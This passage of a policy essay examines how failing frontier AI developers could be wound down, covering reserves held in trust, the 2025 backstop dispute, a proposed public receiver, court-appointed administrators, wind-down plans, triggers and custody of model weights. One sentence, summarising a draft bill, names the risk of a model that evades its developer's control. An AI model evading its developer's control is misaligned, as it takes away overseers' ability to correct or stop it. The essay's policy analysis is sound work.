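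Funds can still fall short. After the stock market fell in 2008, the NRC asked the owners of 18 plants how they would make up apparent gaps. An owner can pay in more, provide a guarantee, or wait for the fund to grow, since the NRC allows up to sixty years to finish decommissioning. Vermont Yankee closed in December 2014 with about $665 million in its fund and an estimated bill of $1.24 billion. Its owner, Entergy, planned to leave the reactor idle for decades while the fund grew and the radioactivity declined. In 2019 Entergy instead sold the plant to NorthStar, a demolition company that promised to finish by 2030.

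An AI developer couldn't wait like this, because its customers would need the service, the filters and the monitoring staff from the first day. It also couldn't save slowly, because it may replace its best model within a year, whereas a reactor's first licence lasts forty years. It would have to fund the reserve before releasing the model, or pay a bank to guarantee the money.

The trust is the part most worth copying, because money that a company holds in a genuine trust for others generally stays out of its bankruptcy estate, so creditors can't claim it. The developer would have to pay in while it was still solvent, because a bankruptcy trustee can sometimes undo transfers that an insolvent company made in its last two years.

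The NRC also bars many of these trusts from buying shares in companies that own reactors. An AI reserve invested in chip makers would probably lose value just when the developer failed, so short-term government bonds would be better. The NRC's minimum leaves out the cost of storing spent fuel, which someone must guard long after the reactor is gone. Fellgate 7, the hypothetical model moved to a government vault, would create a similar cost. If storage cost $2 million a month, the reserve would need another $48 million to cover two years.

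### The dispute over a government backstop

If a developer has no reserve, its customers and lenders may ask the government to pay. The best-known argument about this followed a remark on November 5, 2025, by OpenAI's Sarah Friar, who suggested that the government could "backstop the guarantee that allows the financing to happen" (Tangermann, *Trump Admin Says It's Not Bailing Out the AI Industry*). That argument concerned loans for new data centres, not the cost of closing a company. Friar soon wrote that OpenAI was not seeking such a backstop for its infrastructure commitments.

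The next day Sam Altman wrote that OpenAI did not have or want government guarantees for its data centres, and that taxpayers should not rescue companies that make bad decisions. Tom's Hardware (2025) noted that OpenAI had recently asked the government to extend manufacturers' tax incentives to AI data centres. On November 7, after David Sacks had ruled out a bailout, unnamed officials said the administration had no plans to consider a backstop, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Administration Rules Out AI Backstop Amid OpenAI Uproar* (2025).

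A loan guarantee would commit taxpayers in advance to paying for part of a failure. Suppose the government had guaranteed $50 billion of a developer's data-centre loans. If the developer failed and the buildings and chips sold for $30 billion, taxpayers would owe the lenders $20 billion. None of that money would fund monitoring the model or helping a hospital switch to another, and the guarantee alone would give officials no say over the model's weights.

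Democrats in Congress took different positions. In a letter announced in the Senate Banking Committee's *Warren Presses Trump Administration on Plans to Prop Up OpenAI* (2025), Senator Elizabeth Warren demanded details of any plan to support AI companies. Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez opposed a bailout outright, while Senator Ron Wyden told Quartz he would not approve one unless strict oversight was in place first.

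Officials have since said more about the industry's responsibilities than about what they would do if a developer failed. In September 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent refused to give AI companies a "liability shield" against claims for harm their models cause (Pringle, 2026, *If AI is going to destroy humanity, Scott Bessent says hyperscalers*). Without a shield, the cost of a disaster would fall first on the developer and could bankrupt it, though whether the government would then bail it out is a separate question. In October he dismissed the idea that the AI boom posed a "systemic" economic risk (Ruberry, 2026, *US Treasury Secretary Bessent dismisses AI bubble fears*). Warren and other senators had written to him in January about AI companies' borrowing (Senate Banking Committee, 2026).

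The US government may become a part-owner of OpenAI. In July 2026 the company was in early talks about giving it a 5% stake, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI proposes handing Trump administration 5% stake* (2026). At the $1.25 trillion valuation OpenAI was reportedly seeking in November, that stake would be worth more than $60 billion. Officials deciding whether to let the company fail would then know that the public would lose money along with the other shareholders.

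Critics argue that a bailout has already begun in other forms. The AI Now Institute's *Reject the Bailout for AI Firms* lists tax credits, direct investments and a $1 billion loan to restart a nuclear plant that will power Microsoft's data centres. In November 2026, *How Congress's Permitting Bill Doubles as an AI Bailout* (Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer, 2026) made a similar complaint about the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, a bill before Congress. The same month, the Revolving Door Project's *RDP Calls for Closing the Door to Any Possibility of AI Bailout* (2026) urged Democrats to rule out public money under any circumstances. But subsidies for growth do little to prepare for a developer's failure, and a promise to spend nothing leaves the bankruptcy court in charge of the developer's model weights.

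### A public receiver for AI

The most complete plan for putting someone else in charge is *The Won't Get Fooled Again Act*, by New Consensus, a US think tank that helped develop the Green New Deal. It would turn failed banks and AI companies into public institutions. New Consensus opposes bailouts. It also opposes ordinary bankruptcy, because it expects a bankruptcy sale to send model weights to a foreign adversary or a dominant American company.

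A new Technology Stability Oversight Council would first designate some companies as "systemically important technology institutions". Its members would be the heads of the Treasury, the Federal Trade Commission, the Federal Communications Commission, the government's cybersecurity agency and a new receiver called FDIC-Tech. They would consider whether hospitals, energy companies, banks or governments depended on the company, whether customers could switch, how closely it was tied to the financial system, and how large it was. While still healthy, a designated company would have to keep technical documents, deposit its code in escrow and prepare to keep its services running.

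If a designated company was failing or likely to fail, FDIC-Tech could seize it, remove its managers and run it as a bridge entity, under powers modelled on Title II of the Dodd-Frank Act. It could also issue preservation orders forbidding anyone to delete code, data or weights. These orders would override contracts that required deletion on insolvency.

FDIC-Tech would then permanently convert a failed frontier developer into a public research institute modelled on CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. Scientists, government appointees, employees and civil society groups would have seats on its board, and the institute would work mainly on safety and on models for public use. FDIC-Tech would likewise convert a failed cloud company into a public utility selling computing at regulated prices.

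Existing shareholders would lose everything, and managers could have to return up to five years of bonuses and other pay. The government would take on the company's senior debts, which rank first for repayment, and receive all its shares. To set the price, officials would add the liquidation value of buildings and chips to the value of patents and software that had already earned revenue, then subtract the company's debts. They would not count the brand or expected growth. For example, if a developer had $30 billion of equipment, $15 billion of proven software and $60 billion of debt, its debts would exceed its assets by $15 billion and its shares would be worth nothing.

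A Digital Stability Fund would pay for all this. Designated companies would pay premiums into it, at higher rates if they had more debt, more dangerous models or worse safety records. A tax on advanced chips and large training runs would also help fund the system.

The designation test measures how much people depend on a company but ignores how dangerous its models are. This is a serious gap, because a small developer with few customers and an unreleased model like Fellgate 7 might not qualify. The valuation rule has a similar flaw: because Fellgate 7 had never earned anything, officials would value the developer's most capable and most dangerous asset at zero.

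### Could an industry fund pay for it?

New Consensus promises that taxpayers would pay nothing, but gives no estimate of what the AI fund would cost or raise. Its estimate for the separate bank fund is too high. It expects a 0.05% surcharge on the largest banks' deposits to raise $15 billion to $20 billion a year, which would require $30 trillion to $40 trillion of deposits. All US commercial banks together hold less than $20 trillion, so the surcharge would raise less than $10 billion a year even if every bank paid it.

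By a rough calculation, the AI fund would grow slowly. J.P. Morgan's analysts expected about $5 trillion of spending on AI infrastructure over five years. A 1% levy on that spending would raise about $10 billion a year, so it would take four and a half years to cover the $45 billion of cash that OpenAI expects to use up in 2026. A bridge entity that stopped training new models would need much less, but it might have to honor hundreds of billions of dollars in computing commitments unless the law let it reject them.

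Taking on the senior debts could also be expensive. Suppose lenders with senior claims are owed $40 billion of the $60 billion in the example above. The government would take on this debt and receive assets worth $45 billion. But if a wave of failures halved the price of the equipment, the assets would be worth only $30 billion, and the fund would have to pay the other $10 billion. Paying the lenders in full would look much like a bailout to the shareholders and suppliers who got nothing.

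Deposit insurance works partly because thousands of banks pay into one fund and few fail in the same year. Only a handful of companies would pay into a fund for frontier developers. If investors stopped funding the whole industry, the remaining developers would be asked to pay more just as they were running short of money.

The research institute would also need an income after the conversion. CERN spends less than $2 billion a year, a small fraction of what a frontier developer spends. An institute with CERN's budget could guard old weights and study how to make models safe, but it couldn't keep training models that matched those of private companies. New Consensus hopes fees and licences would help but would also forbid mass layoffs, so the institute would start with the payroll of a much richer company.

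### Legal challenges

Companies would probably begin by contesting their designation. After 2010, federal regulators used a similar power to designate four financial companies that were not banks: AIG, General Electric's finance arm, Prudential and MetLife. MetLife sued, and in 2016 a judge cancelled its designation, partly because officials had not considered what designation would cost the company. By the end of 2018, none of the four was still designated.

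A seizure would lead to a harder dispute over money. New Consensus argues that shareholders would have nothing left to lose, which is true if the company is clearly insolvent. But FDIC-Tech could act when a company was only "likely to fail", and the formula would leave out the expected growth that makes AI developers' shares so valuable.

Congress may not be able to set the compensation by formula. In *Monongahela Navigation Company v. United States* (1893), the government was taking a lock and dam the company had built, and Congress had ordered that the payment exclude the value of the company's right to collect tolls. The Supreme Court rejected this, holding that courts, not Congress, decide what compensation the Constitution requires. A rule that valued a developer's expected revenue at zero would face the same objection, at least if the developer was still solvent.

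Creditors might have the stronger case. In an auction, a rival might have paid $20 billion for weights that the formula valued at $3 billion, and lenders and suppliers would have shared the difference. Penn Central, the largest railway in the north-eastern United States, is a useful precedent. It went bankrupt in 1970, and in 1976 Congress transferred its tracks and trains to Conrail, a new government-backed company. The Supreme Court allowed the plan because the old owners could sue the government for any shortfall in payment. They sued, and the government eventually settled for $2.1 billion, although officials had valued the property at little more than scrap.

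The plan also relies on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president prioritise defence orders and control how materials and facilities are distributed. New Consensus would use it to allocate a failing developer's computers and intellectual property to FDIC-Tech. But the law's separate power to requisition property expired in 1953, so it is very doubtful that the president could use it to transfer ownership of a model. Congress would do better to create a new power and specify what the receiver could take.

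### Open research and guarded weights

New Consensus would treat a failed developer's weights as a public good and give academic and non-profit researchers access to them under strict safety protocols. It also rejects ordinary bankruptcy because the weights might reach hostile governments. Both aims are reasonable, but they conflict if access means sending out copies. If 200 universities each received a copy, and each had a 0.5% chance a year of having it stolen, the chance of at least one theft in the first year would be about 63%.

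The institute could keep the weights on its own computers and let researchers send in experiments. Many studies of a model's behaviour need only its answers. Research on how a model works inside needs measurements taken while it runs, but the institute's staff could run the researchers' code and check the results before releasing them. This would be slower than letting researchers download the model, and would disappoint anyone who expected to do so.

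Preservation orders would stop panicking managers from destroying evidence, but they could also delay the deletion of a model too dangerous to keep. The plan would also limit regulators' power to make companies destroy models trained on illegally collected data, a power the Federal Trade Commission used against Everalbum. Instead, FDIC-Tech would "sanitize" such models for research. Nobody can yet reliably remove everything a model learned from particular people, so the families in the Character.AI case would probably object.

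### A state agency with a frontier model

A government that only stores a model can lock it away and split the key among several holders, but the institute would be running its model every day. CERN's founding agreement bars it from military work and requires it to make its results public. But the government might justify taking over an AI developer by calling its model essential to national defence, which would make it awkward to refuse the armed forces access. A president who wanted to use the model for surveillance would find its computers, staff and customers already under public control.

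FDIC-Tech would also have conflicting jobs. It would help decide which private developers to designate, rely on their premiums, and be responsible for an institute that competed with them. It could favour its own institute, or let a struggling private developer keep operating too long because another takeover would drain the fund.

The takeover might also be hard to end. New Consensus cites as a model the federal conservatorship of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two mortgage companies that the government took control of in September 2008. Both were still in conservatorship at the end of 2025. New Consensus intends its conversions to be permanent, but a bridge entity could have a fixed deadline. The government kept Conrail's freight trains running and sold the company to private owners in 1987 for less than $2 billion, after taxpayers had put in about $7 billion.

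### A public cloud instead of a takeover

Ramzanali (2026), a technology policy director at Vanderbilt University and former White House official, argues in *After the AI Crash* that Congress should not bail out AI companies, related technology firms or their financiers. If Congress helped them anyway, Ramzanali argues, the public should get something of comparable value in return, such as shares.

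He expects trouble to start among less famous companies. Some are "neoclouds", which rent computing to larger cloud companies and often borrow against their chips. CoreWeave, the best known, had $14 billion of debt and $5 billion of revenue in 2025. Others are special-purpose companies, each set up only to own a single data centre. In The Capitol Forum's *Transcript of Conference Call* (2026), he compared such a company to Lehman Brothers, because its failure might reveal how closely the others were connected.

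If a frontier AI developer went bankrupt, federally funded research centres could buy its data centres cheaply at auction. Most of these buyers would probably be the Department of Energy's national laboratories, which already run large computers. A National Science Foundation programme that gives researchers computing time could then share out the capacity. Public buyers would have to avoid bidding up the prices.

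This has a legal advantage over New Consensus's plan. The government would need no power to seize anything, and the auction would set the price, so former owners would have little to sue over. But the proposal is mainly about equipment. None of the eight groups of policies in Ramzanali's paper covers appointing a receiver for an AI developer or deciding who should hold its weights. A laboratory's purchase of a data centre could also come months after a hospital had lost its model, which would be too late to help the hospital.

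The two approaches could still work together. A national laboratory with spare computing capacity could run a failed developer's model for its last critical users, or store a model that no buyer could keep secure. The laboratory would need an agreement in place before the failure and permission to run someone else's software.

Ramzanali's expectation of a crash is less convincing than it was in March. It relied partly on the two leading developers' 2025 revenue, $13 billion for OpenAI and $4 billion for Anthropic. Anthropic alone took in as much as that combined total in the third quarter of 2026. His point about connected companies has held up better. Two banks are financing an $8 billion data centre planned for Anthropic, and Google guarantees the financing. If Anthropic stopped paying, part of the cost could fall on Google, which is also one of Anthropic's investors and suppliers.

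Interviewed by Hendrix (2026) in *What to Do If the AI Bubble Bursts*, Ramzanali said that a bailout of an AI company would lack the usual justification, since OpenAI and Anthropic have no depositors who could start a run. That is a good reason not to rescue shareholders, but a weaker one for refusing to lend money to a receiver for six months while hospitals move to another model.

### A court-appointed administrator

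Congress could also leave failed developers in bankruptcy court and change who runs the case. US law already does this for railways. When a railway goes bankrupt, its managers can't stay in charge as they usually do in Chapter 11. The transportation secretary submits five names, and the US Trustee appoints one as trustee. The judge and the trustee must consider the public interest as well as the interests of creditors and shareholders. The railway generally can't abandon a line unless the judge finds that doing so is consistent with the public interest.

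An AI version could require the administrator to keep critical users connected, maintain the safeguards and protect every copy of the weights. A federal agency could keep a list of candidates with security clearances who had already practised a handover. The judge could then accept a lower bid from a safer buyer, such as the rival that offered $2.1 billion for Fellgate 6, without having to justify it as better for creditors.

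This approach would keep the automatic stay, the power to reject unneeded computing contracts and a known order of payment. Courts would also check the government, because an official who wanted the model for surveillance would have to ask a judge, usually in public and with other parties able to object.

An administrator with public duties would still need money. The railroad Penn Central had a trustee with such duties, and it lost so much that Congress had to create Conrail. Congress could let an administrator take out new loans that are repaid before existing ones, which would leave existing lenders bearing much of the cost. Lenders would then charge healthy developers more for loans or require them to hold a reserve. A judge might need days to appoint an administrator, while a thief can copy the weights in less than an hour, so the developer would have to freeze its models before the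 first hearing.

### A private sale

A healthy rival could take over faster than any agency or court. It would bring chips, engineers and money, and the public might pay nothing. If the board sold the company before it went bankrupt, customers might notice no change except the name on their bills.

New Consensus objects that sales like this make the largest companies even larger. When First Republic Bank failed in 2023, JPMorgan Chase, already the biggest US bank, bought most of it. There are far fewer frontier developers than banks, so one purchase could remove a fifth or a quarter of the competition. A private buyer can also ask for public help. When JPMorgan bought the investment bank Bear Stearns in 2008, the Federal Reserve lent about $29 billion against assets that JPMorgan did not want to take on alone.

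A sale also depends on finding a rival with cash to spare, and on somebody checking that it could guard the weights.

### Matching the receiver to the failure

A court-appointed administrator looks like the best default when a single developer becomes insolvent. The administrator would have a duty to customers and the public, and the state wouldn't end up owning a frontier model. The administrator could still choose a private sale, but would have to reject any buyer that planned to dismiss the safety team.

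A public receiver would be more useful if several developers failed together and nobody could buy them. In that situation, the bridge entity in New Consensus's plan is more convincing than the permanent institute. The receiver could run services for up to a year, and any extension would need Congress's approval. A model like Fellgate 7 should go to a secure public custodian in either case, because neither a court nor a bridge entity should have to learn how to guard it during a crisis.

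The developer's own reserve should pay first, since its customers and investors benefited from the business. An industry fund could cover the rest, and the Treasury could lend to the fund if it ran short. The surviving developers would repay that loan over ten years. The money should pay for computing, safeguards, staff and custody of the model weights, and none of it should go to shareholders or to lenders for their old loans. If the surviving developers also failed, taxpayers would lose money, but it would have paid for hospitals to switch models and for someone to guard the weights.

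## Should supervisors require wind-down plans in advance?

A reserve held in trust, a custodian with a secure vault and a cloud host willing to keep hospitals connected are useful only if a developer arranges them before it fails. No US law requires this, and a company raising billions of dollars to grow has little desire to spend time and money planning its own closure, or to let investors see it doing so.

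### Recovery, solvent exit and resolution plans

Banks may write up to three plans, depending on how much trouble they are preparing for. A recovery plan is for a firm that intends to survive. An AI developer's recovery plan might include selling new shares, pausing a training run or renegotiating computing contracts. A solvent exit plan is for a firm that will close before its money runs out, and a resolution plan is for one that has already failed. UK Finance's *Responds to PRA Consultation on Solvent Exit Planning* places solvent exit between recovery and resolution.

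A developer could need all of these plans within a year, and the hardest decision is when to give up on recovery. Suppose it has ten months of cash in January and starts looking for investors. By May nobody has invested, but it still has enough money to close properly. If it keeps looking until October, it can no longer pay its suppliers, and the people who were supposed to carry out the resolution plan may have left.

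A government ban could also lead to a solvent exit, if it left a developer with money but no business worth continuing.

### Britain's solvent exit rules

Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises banks and insurers, has rules that are close to a ready-made model. Since October 2025, smaller banks and building societies have had to prepare for a solvent exit, however unlikely it seems. The PRA's *Solvent exit planning for non-systemic banks and building societies* requires firms to write a fairly short "solvent exit analysis" in normal times, and a detailed execution plan only when closing becomes a reasonable prospect or the PRA asks for one.

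The analysis covers the steps needed to close the firm, the signs that it may be time to start closing, the likely obstacles, and the money and people required. It also covers who makes the decisions, what the firm will tell those affected, and how it checks its own work. A named executive is accountable for the analysis, and the firm updates it at least every three years and after any important change. An AI developer that replaces its best model every year would have to update its plan more often.

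Much of this would suit an AI developer. The PRA's examples of reasons to close include a governance failure and the loss of permission to operate, as well as financial trouble. Its examples of obstacles include key staff leaving, long property leases, customers nobody can trace, and services that other firms can't easily replace. The firm must also work out the least money it would need to finish closing.

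The PRA doesn't routinely grade these documents, but firms must hand them over on request. In its response to comments, *Solvent exit planning for non-systemic banks and building societies* (2024), the PRA refused to provide a template, partly because it feared that firms would treat planning as form-filling. It also warned that a plan that relies heavily on a willing buyer may be unrealistic. A frontier developer's plan to sell itself to a rival would have the same problem.

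The PRA estimated that each firm would spend £25,000 to £75,000 on its first analysis and £10,000 to £25,000 a year afterwards. Three of the eight organisations that commented thought this was too low because small firms would have to hire specialists. Even ten times the PRA's estimate would be far less than the cost of the most expensive US living wills. Insurers had until June 2026 to write their analyses, according to Financial Institutions News' *PRA publishes 2026 supervisory plans* (2026).

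### How good are firms' plans?

The British rules are too new to have much of a record. The published evidence is about written plans rather than actual wind-downs, and most of it is discouraging. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises many other British financial firms, gives them guidance on wind-down plans. During the Covid-19 pandemic it examined some of the largest firms in several markets, and its *Observations on wind-down planning* (2022) reports "widespread weakness in wind-down planning".

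Many firms assumed they would start winding down with their usual amount of cash, although firms often close because they are short of cash. Others did not consider when money would come in and go out. In the FCA's worked example, a firm's cash falls from about £75 million to £4 million before it sells its assets, then recovers to £36 million by the end. The final figure alone would not show that the firm had nearly run out of cash halfway through.

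The PRA found similar problems when it reviewed the recovery plans of about 70 smaller banks and building societies. According to Simpson's *Recovery planning*, the main weaknesses were in the crises firms imagined and their estimates of how much money they could raise.

These firms had written guidance and experienced supervisors, and an insurance broker is simpler to wind down than a frontier developer, so the first AI plans would probably be poor too. But the FCA's review helped by giving firms feedback and encouraging many of them to hold extra cash for a wind-down. That is a reason to inspect AI developers' plans instead of just collecting them.

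### What would an AI developer's plan contain?

The table lists the parts of a plan and a way to test each one.

| Part | What the developer prepares | How a supervisor could test it |
|---|---|---|
| Triggers | Levels of cash, staffing and supplier trouble at which the board must act | Apply them to the past two years' figures |
| Decision-makers | A named executive and a deputy, either of whom can freeze every model | Telephone both on a Sunday night |
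| Asset inventory | A list of all weights, checkpoints, dangerous files and keys | Hide a harmless file the size of a model and see whether staff find it |
| Custodian | A signed agreement with somebody fit to hold any model too dangerous to sell | Restore a retired model from the custodian's copy |
| Service map | The critical users, the resellers they buy through, and how long each could manage without the model | Contact 20 users and check the details |
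| Retained staff | Signed bonus agreements with enough people to monitor the models at all hours | Count how many could leave before a shift went uncovered |
| Funding | A reserve held in trust | Recalculate it with customers leaving a month early |
| Rehearsals | A yearly exercise and a list of what went wrong | Choose the date and watch |

The rehearsals matter most, because the other parts can look convincing on paper. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, propose a similar test for the power to halt an AI system, arguing that a developer that has never tried this power can only claim to have it. They would ask for a named person, a date, a number that outsiders can check, and a stop that somebody has used or tested. A wind-down plan could meet the same standard. For example, a developer could report that on March 14 its staff took 50 minutes to freeze all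 its models and found 41 of 43 known copies.

### When should the triggers go off?

The FCA found that many firms had no numerical trigger, or had chosen one without working out what a wind-down would cost. A cash trigger has to leave enough money for closing and enough time to decide:

Trigger = cost of the wind-down + (monthly cash loss × months needed to decide)

The hypothetical developer in the reserve calculation needed $950 million to close if customers left early. Suppose it is losing $200 million a month, and its board would need two months to approach one last investor and approve a closure. The board should start deciding when the company's cash, including the reserve, falls to $1.35 billion, because at $950 million it would have to begin closing the same day. An earlier warning at $2.15 billion would give it six months before that point, enough time to write a detailed execution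 plan.

Cash triggers would not have gone off in June 2026, when Anthropic had plenty of money but could not offer its two newest models. So the developer also needs triggers for a government ban, a cloud host's notice that it will end a contract, and a monitoring team too small to cover every shift. The staffing trigger may be the most useful, because people can leave well before the money runs out.

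The PRA does not expect a firm to close automatically when it reaches a warning level. That is sensible for AI too, since a developer could raise $5 billion within days of reaching its warning level. But steps that do little harm if the warning is false could be automatic, such as stopping storage systems from erasing logs, recounting the copies of the weights and asking the custodian to stand by.

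Early triggers could cause the departures they are meant to prepare for. Three organisations warned the PRA that publicity about a solvent exit could lower the price of a firm's assets or lead depositors to withdraw money. If AI engineers heard that their employer had reached its first trigger, some of the best might leave that week and set off the staffing trigger. A developer could reduce this risk by signing the bonus agreements in advance and reporting the first trigger only to its supervisor.

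A publicly traded company could not maintain secrecy for long, because it must tell investors if there is serious doubt that it can stay in business. The PRA left firms to reconcile their plans with such disclosure rules. Even so, a later trigger would only delay departures until the company had less money to persuade anyone to stay.

### Would the plan help thieves?

A thief who obtained a good inventory would learn where every copy of the weights is and who can open it. The list of retained staff would identify people worth bribing. Rosenbacke and colleagues accept that records like these can reveal weaknesses, and they suggest publishing only a record's existence and its outcome, while the supervisor keeps the evidence.

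Supervisors can be hacked too. In 2025 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises US national banks, disclosed that intruders had read its staff's emails, some of which contained sensitive information about banks' finances. An AI supervisor should therefore inspect the inventory at the developer's offices rather than take a copy. The custodian could hold an encrypted copy for emergencies, with the key divided among several people.

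Theft remains a risk throughout the closure. The Payments Association's *Wind-down planning for payments services providers and electronic money institutions* lists strong cyber controls during a wind-down among the FCA's expectations for payment firms. An inventory of model copies gives thieves something new to steal, but a developer can't guard every copy without one.

### What do the US bills require?

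Congress had three serious bills on frontier AI before it by December 2026, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. These powers cover whether a model is safe to build or release, but they would not require a developer to decide in advance who would guard the model if the company failed.

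The MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff, would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. This would make wind-down planning more important, because a refusal could leave a developer with weights that cost money to guard and earn nothing. If the model had cost billions to train, the refusal might also ruin the company. It would be reasonable to require applicants to name a custodian for the weights and show that they could pay for two years of storage.

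The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. The evaluators might notice a shrinking safety team before any creditor did, but they would need the power to act on it.

The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of the three. The version introduced in July would set different requirements for developers of different sizes. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) lists the requirements in the sponsors' summary: model cards (documents that describe a model), risk-management frameworks, independent audits, incident reports and continuing assessments. Representative Lori Trahan has since revised the bill. None of the listed requirements is a plan for the developer's failure, but Congress could add one to the risk-management framework and have the auditors check it.

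Lawmakers also discuss "kill switches", or ways to turn off a dangerous model. A kill switch would be useful on the day the model is shut down, but it would not move customers such as hospitals to another supplier or delete the model's weights.

### What do the blueprints propose?

*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, published by the US advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), is one of the most detailed proposals for a federal law. It would not require developers to plan for insolvency, a wind-down or custody of the weights, but several of its features would make such a duty easy to add. Each developer would name an officer responsible for its safety framework and file confidential reports every quarter. Government examiners would supervise developers continuously, much as the Federal Reserve supervises the largest banks. Officials could recall a dangerous model immediately,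 but the order would lapse after 72 hours unless they asked a court to extend it.

ARI's rules would cover only developers that have trained, or started to train, a very large model and have spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. This threshold exempts small companies, but it could also exempt failing ones. A developer that stopped training in January to save cash would no longer be covered the following January, even if it still served hospitals and held dangerous weights. Like California's law, the rules would not cover an investment fund that bought the weights and trained nothing. A better rule would cover a developer until it had sold, deleted or handed over its last dangerous model, and would then cover whoever received it.

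In September, ARI (2026) and other groups, including Consumer Reports and Public Citizen, sent the Senate a list of minimum demands. They asked for binding safety standards, independent evaluations and freedom for states to go further, but not for any preparation for a developer's failure.

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) proposes yearly audits, reports of serious incidents and security for unreleased weights. The government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation would test the most capable models before release but could not block them. OpenAI's proposed minimum requirements do not cover insolvency or a change of owner. A custody duty would fit naturally in the security requirement, which already treats theft of the weights as a public danger.

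Anthropic's draft AI bill could make early action harder. Under the confidential draft, which Politico obtained in October, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports*, 2026). The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evaded its developer's control. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argued that these conditions might make it harder to stop a dangerous release than it is now.

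A developer that was slowly losing its monitoring staff might not meet that test until an attack was close. A separate duty to wind down in an orderly way could apply earlier, because a supervisor would only have to show that the developer had crossed one of its own triggers.

New Consensus's plan for a public receiver goes further than these bills and blueprints by requiring designated companies to prepare for failure while they are still healthy.

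### Could contracts do the same job?

A developer's funders, suppliers and customers could ask for a plan without waiting for Congress. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest that these parties make outside supervision a condition of funding, insurance and computing power. The same approach would work for a wind-down plan, though each party would want different things from it.

A lender could require a reserve and a yearly rehearsal. If the developer broke its promise, the usual remedy would be to demand repayment, which might cause the developer to fail. It would be better to lend in instalments and release each one after a successful rehearsal. Lenders want the weights to sell for a high price, so they are unlikely to insist on deleting a model that somebody would buy.

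An insurer that must pay for harm caused by a stolen model has a stronger interest in the model's custody, and could offer cheaper cover to developers with a tested wind-down plan. A developer would also need "run-off" cover, which pays claims that arrive after a business has closed, and would have to buy it while it still had money.

A cloud host could promise to run the model for critical users, such as hospitals, for 90 days after the developer failed. A bankrupt developer can reject its own contracts, so each user would need a direct agreement with the host, which would still be solvent. The reserve would pay for the hosting. The host would also need a licence to run the model and enough safety staff to do it properly.

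Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that contracts bind only willing developers, since others can withdraw, restructure or move the work elsewhere. Anthropic raised so much from its share sale in November 2026 that no single lender has much power over it. A cautious lender may also lose business to one that asks fewer questions.

Banking offers an encouraging precedent, however. Before the United States had a central bank, New York's banks examined one another through their clearing house, which could suspend or expel a bank that failed its inspection. Legal regulation later replaced this system. Frontier developers could start similarly, with an agreement that takes effect once, say, four of them have signed, so the early signers would not bear the burden alone.

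### The argument for a legal duty

The strongest reason for a legal duty to plan in advance is that some work can't wait for a court. Character.AI held its auction 50 days after it filed for bankruptcy, which is fast for a court case, but somebody can copy a frontier model in less than an hour. A failing developer also has reasons to save money on safety staff, while much of the harm from a stolen model would fall on people who have no contract with the company and so can't negotiate protection.

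A duty to write wind-down plans would also remove a stigma. If only one developer published a plan for its own closure, customers might wonder whether it expected to fail. They could infer nothing about a company's prospects from a plan that every developer had to write.

Bankruptcy law provides another argument for a legal requirement. A trustee can reject a developer's contract with a custodian but generally has to obey safety laws while running the business. A statute requiring the developer to keep its weights with a qualified custodian would therefore be more likely to survive a bankruptcy than a private promise. It would also give a court a specific duty to enforce, which was decisive in Canada's Redwater case. The statute should state that the duty continues after the business stops operating, since US courts disagree about whether it would under existing law.

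### Would anyone use the plans?

In March 2023, officials dealt with two failing banks largely without using living wills. Wind-down plans for AI developers could also go unused, especially if investors lost confidence in every developer at once. In that case, a prediction that a rival would buy the failing company would be useless.

Other parts of the plan would still be useful. A receiver who ignored the proposed sale would want the inventory, the list of hospitals and the phone number of the person who could freeze the models, and the reserve would pay for monitoring. The FDIC's 2026 proposal follows similar reasoning, as it would drop banks' hypothetical failure scenarios but keep the practical details. An AI supervisor should likewise ask for practical arrangements and spend little time on forecasts.

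### What would it cost small developers?

Rosenbacke and colleagues note that the largest developers can most easily bear the fixed costs of oversight. Writing a short plan would not be the main problem, because a company that can spend $100 million on training could afford the plan even if it cost £750,000, ten times the PRA's highest estimate for a first analysis.

Guarding a dangerous model is much more expensive. Two years of storage for a model like Fellgate 7 would cost $48 million whether the developer earned $30 million a year or $30 billion. Developers could share a custodian to reduce the cost. A small developer could also plan to delete its model, which is cheap if it has kept good records of the copies. Exempting small developers altogether would be a mistake, because a model is no less dangerous when a small company owns it. A developer whose models are no more capable than ones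 anyone can download should not need a custody plan.

### Would lenders expect a rescue?

If officials listed the developers whose failure would harm the country, lenders might assume the government would save those companies. Basing a legal duty on what a developer's models can do, rather than on the company's importance, could avoid part of this problem. The law could also prohibit paying any of the reserve to shareholders or existing lenders.

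Officials might break that promise in a panic. But the expectation of a rescue arose without a planning rule, since OpenAI's finance chief was already talking about a federal backstop in 2025. If a government knows how to close a developer, it at least has an alternative to saving it.

### What if the developer is part of a larger company?

Google, Microsoft and Meta build advanced models inside much larger businesses. Their AI divisions are unlikely to go bankrupt separately, and the parent company could pay for a wind-down out of ordinary income. A guarantee from the parent might replace most of the reserve that a developer would otherwise set aside for a wind-down, as it can for nuclear operators.

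The parent could still close the division, sell it, or lose permission to offer a model. The main difficulty then would be separating the model from the parent's other products. If a government banned Google's main Gemini model at short notice, the company would need to know which parts of its search engine, email and cloud business depended on it. A plan for a division should list those products and explain how each could work without the model.

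British financial firms have done badly at wind-down planning. The FCA found that many firms in larger groups relied on their parent companies for computer systems, contracts and money, and that some openly assumed the parent would survive. Some planned to transfer the parent's contracts to themselves during a wind-down, but the FCA thought this would take too long to be credible.

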